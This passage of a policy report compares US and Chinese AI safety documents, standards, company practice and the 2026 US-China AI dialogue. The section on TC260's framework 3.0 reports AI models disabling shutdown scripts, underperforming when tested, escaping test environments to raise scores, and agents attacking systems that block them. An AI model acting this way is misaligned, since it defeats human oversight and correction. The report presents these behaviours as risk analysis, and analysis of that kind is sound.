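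The method also has a decent defence. The comparison was meant to find topics for dialogue, and a shared word can be enough to start a conversation in which each side learns what the other means. A shared word is much weaker evidence that they could sign an agreement, so a strong grade is best read as a reason to meet.

The comparison leaves out joint international statements, some of which appear in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). One is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both governments signed and which mentions risks from misuse and loss of control. Leaving these out was sensible, because diplomats often choose wording that lets each side keep its own interpretation. The paper also proposes interviews with experts as future work. People who have taken part in US-China talks can report what the other side meant, which policy documents don't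 show. They also know how talks break down. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, by a veteran US diplomat who now works on AI safety, describes how China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, a suspension that a well-chosen topic would not have prevented.

### What a fresh sample would probably change

Someone who repeated the study in December 2026 would probably still grade transparency and reliability as strong. Both grades rest on NIST's framework, which came out before Biden's order and did not depend on it. Using AI for safety would probably stay strong too, at least in the study's broad sense of the term, because Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities with the AI industry's help.

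The effect on convening is less certain. Trump's order provides for work with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, but lacks the broad public consultation in Biden's. This could bring the US closer to Chinese practice, because both countries would now rely mainly on government and industry. US coverage of bias and discrimination would probably fall, since much of it came from the rescinded order.

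Licensing would most likely drop to weak, for the reasons above, but that could change again if Congress acts. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft in September that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a law would bring US licensing closer to Chinese practice. It would also add important US material to the study's liability category, though that material might not match anything in China.

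The rating for external auditing may stay moderate, but with better evidence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leaders of Trump's AI task force and of AI companies agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The agreement is not binding. A House bill would require outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In China, state bodies or organizations with close ties to the state do much of the outside testing, so the two countries may mean different things by "external".

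The US and China still share the idea of watermarking, but its legal force differs between them. The US evidence in the study included voluntary company pledges to label AI-generated content. China has labelling requirements, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes them as a driver of tougher enforcement this year. A coder grading mainly on the idea would keep the moderate grade, while one grading on obligations might lower it.

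Privacy could stay weak because the imbalance might reverse. In the original sample, the US documents contained more about protecting privacy with technology. If a new sample included the Personal Information Protection Law and dropped Biden's order, most of the privacy material would probably come from China.

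## Frontier AI risk in Chinese documents, company practice and talks

Of the topics in the 44-document study, "dangerous capabilities" matters most for AI safety. These are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm or threaten national security, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting outside human control. They are mainly a concern with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The study gave this topic a moderate grade overall, but the US and Chinese documents agreed much more about some dangers than others.

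Siddiqui and colleagues found the most agreement on chemical and biological weapons. Biden's order mentioned them often, and its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. In China, TC260 mentioned using AI to create such weapons in a 2024 version of its generative AI standard, but removed the passage in a later draft. The authors don't explain why. TC260 may have considered the risk remote, or thought the passage didn't belong in a standard for public chatbots.

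The two countries also shared some concerns about cyberattacks. TC260 noted that people might use AI to write malware, while the US also worried about American investment improving a rival's cyber capabilities. US companies wrote about dangerously persuasive AI, which Chinese documents hardly mentioned, although China has long regulated algorithms that can sway public opinion. The widest gap was over loss of control. The paper found some Chinese concern about models that act on their own, copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of this in the US.

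### What a model says and what it enables

In the sample, the closest thing to a Chinese test for dangerous capabilities was a safety benchmark from CAICT, which covered more than 20 items, including hazardous chemicals. CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of laws and regulations that also included gambling and pornography. It later renamed the category to refer to bottom lines or red lines.

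This kind of test checks what a model says. A tester might ask a model 100 questions about making a banned chemical and count how many it refuses to answer. The US documents focused more on what a model enables someone to do. To measure that, a tester could give two groups of people the same difficult chemistry task, letting both use the internet but only one use the model. If the group with the model does much better, researchers call the improvement "uplift".

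A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. It might repeat a textbook fact about a poison, which would count against it in a content test but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Another model might refuse every direct question about the poison but still help with a series of harmless-looking steps towards making it. Refusal rates are also a poor guide to models that anyone can download, because users may be able to remove the safeguards.

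Content tests are even less useful for assessing the risk of loss of control, because a model can give an acceptable answer about whether people should be able to switch it off and then interfere when someone tries.

Chinese developers knew about the American approach. Tencent referred to US evaluations in a white paper. Baichuan published results on alignment and general capabilities, but not on dangerous capabilities.

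### TC260's safety framework

GB/T 45654-2025, the current version of the generative AI standard, is still mainly a guide to filing. TC260 sets out its broader view of AI risk in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed a year later with a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

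TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) that the CAC guided the work and that research institutes and companies took part.

Much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. TC260 warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. It also describes models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or take computing resources without permission. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

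A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Some deliberately performed worse when they recognised that they were being tested. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. On cyberattacks, TC260 goes well beyond malware and warns that an AI agent with a legitimate task may, without being told to, attack a system that blocks it.

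These concerns are about what models do, which is a change from the documents Siddiqui and colleagues read in 2024. But TC260 still counts illegal output as a risk and still treats other countries' export controls as a threat to the safety of China's AI supply chain. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority.

The framework isn't binding. Carnegie Endowment said so of version 2.0, but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. This has some precedent, since companies followed TC260-003 closely once they needed it for the CAC's security assessment. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's priorities for 2026 included standards on agent safety and AI safety guardrails, so parts of the framework may also become standards that companies follow.

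### What companies and researchers do

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments from CAICT that December. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier AI, with red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines meant to give early warning.

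Some companies also appear to be acting on frontier AI risk. In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance.

However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies keep their pledges. Companies submit security assessments of public chatbots to the CAC but do not release them, and they may run other tests that they never publish.

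Research output is easier to follow. In its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. Concordia also found a growing amount of work on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" in language models. But a paper that proposes such a test doesn't show that any company has used it before launching a model.

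Concordia now tests frontier models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Is China converging on frontier safety?

One reading of this evidence is that Chinese officials and developers are coming to worry about the same things as their Western counterparts. TC260's framework supports this reading, as do the AI regulator's 2026 warnings about biology and loss of control. At the World AI Conference in 2025, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank also warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to AI Safety in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing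 for some of the risks that researchers at the US company Anthropic were warning about.

The other reading is that political control still comes first. A company must show that its chatbot refuses forbidden questions before launching it, but need not show that the model can't help build a weapon. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* mentions an interview about Chinese frontier AI regulation. According to the newsletter, this regulation does not require regular red-teaming (adversarial testing) and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

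Some official concern is also limited in scope or urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that China's arms control white paper raised the risks of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address AI's part in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

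The two readings are partly about different things. The case for convergence is strong for what Chinese experts and standards bodies write, but much weaker for what companies have to do. A Chinese rule that made a launch depend on tests for dangerous capabilities would strengthen the case for companies. The US has no such rule either, since Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation, so its absence in China doesn't show that China is simply behind.

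### The study's four recommendations

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended a different kind of forum for each kind of topic:

1. The two governments should strengthen their official dialogue on national security issues. They could discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors, such as skilled hacking groups that might steal model weights.
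2. Technical experts should discuss standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or in new ones. They should stick to the safety of commercial products and leave national security out.
3. Industry groups that work on labelling AI-generated content should involve Chinese companies or set up a separate dialogue with them. The authors suggested the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which already includes leading US companies.
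4. Track II dialogues should take on newer ideas. Legal scholars could compare compute thresholds and model registration, while scientists at IDAIS could discuss using AI to make AI safer.

This division is sensible because work on watermarks can continue during a dispute over weapons. It may be hard to maintain, though. Adversarial testing is listed as a commercial topic, but a tester who tries to make a model write malware is also doing national security work.

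The authors saw IDAIS as evidence that the official dialogue could reach agreement on red lines. The scientists' 2024 Beijing statement said that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this. Nor should they substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. That last red line is about uplift, so Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a stricter standard than CAICT's content test, though they had no authority to commit their governments to it.

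### Which safety research rivals could share

Agreeing on a topic for talks is easier than doing technical work together, which might give away secrets. Ben Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 co-authors examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Bucknall and Siddiqui contributed equally. They asked whether cooperation in a given area could:

- push forward the most advanced AI capabilities in general
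- help a rival catch up or get ahead
- expose sensitive information
- give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They then applied these criteria to four areas.

| Area | Example | Main concerns | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors might see sensitive hardware or security systems; a rival might hide a backdoor | Better |
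| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident | States may bend standards towards their own interests | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival might use it to build more capable or harmful AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance might help a rival | Harder |

Verification methods let one party check that another is keeping an agreement about AI. They do well on these criteria because they can be limited to confirming a claim that someone has already made. The authors compare them with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To make backdoors harder to hide, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

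Many of these tools barely exist. The paper calls secure methods for verifying the use of computing hardware "nascent" and says that formal proofs of safety are severely underdeveloped for language models. Verification may therefore be a good subject for joint research long before it can support a treaty. The paper compares only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so a low-risk area isn't necessarily the most valuable one.

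The 44-document study recommended that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities. In this paper, however, Bucknall and co-authors put evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, partly because a good test for a dangerous ability also gives developers a target. The two papers are compatible if governments agree on what to test for and which results are unacceptable but keep their most sensitive methods to themselves, an arrangement closer to a protocol than to a joint evaluation.

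#### Co-authorship

In 2017, China overtook the UK as US researchers' most common foreign partner on AI safety papers, and it kept that position for the rest of the period studied. Most US AI safety papers still had no foreign co-author.

The authors left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Their figures therefore stop before 2023, when AI first became a subject for the US and Chinese presidents, and can't show whether joint research has continued despite that attention. The figures are better evidence that such research is possible than that it is common now.

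#### The Fudan interview

Siddiqui made a similar case alone in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), speaking personally rather than for SAIF. The centre published the interview on 25 March 2026, but it probably took place around mid-2025, because Siddiqui describes the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as recent, and the finished code came out in July 2025.

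In an interview, Siddiqui argues that any future US-China agreement on advanced AI will need trustworthy verification because the two countries trust each other so little. Siddiqui also calls for more joint testing between AI institutes and national laboratories, including in small groups of countries such as Singapore, China and the UK, and hopes this would build shared skills and a common vocabulary for AI risks.

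Joint testing is more ambitious than the cooperation favoured in Siddiqui's paper with Bucknall, since it may require giving foreign testers privileged access to a model. Starting with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model's safeguards hold up in different languages, would avoid some of the danger. In China, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety group, has suggested a similar step, exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

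### The 2026 talks

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

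Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026. They formally established it during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November.

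*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements about the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The wording was otherwise nearly the same.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is at least partly similar to the study's first recommendation.

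| The study's first recommendation | Public position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the official dialogue | The two governments have set one up |
| Discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities | Bessent expected an exchange on testing before release |
| Agree on which dangers to test for, and on red lines | Not in the September announcements |
| Limit the spread of advanced AI to non-state actors | Not in the September announcements |

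The incident channel goes beyond the study's recommendation and is closer to the protocols Bucknall and co-authors discuss. They advised countries to define an "AI incident" and decide what information to share and with whom. Those details are still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an AI agent from a US company broke into a Chinese server and did little damage, the US might consider it a minor fault while China considered it an attack that warranted a warning.

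Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but much harder to verify. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the AI dialogue planned for that month.

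The leaders still disagreed about rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Export controls, which had divided the two sides in Geneva, also remained a problem. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted new US restrictions on AI chips among the main threats to the improved relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
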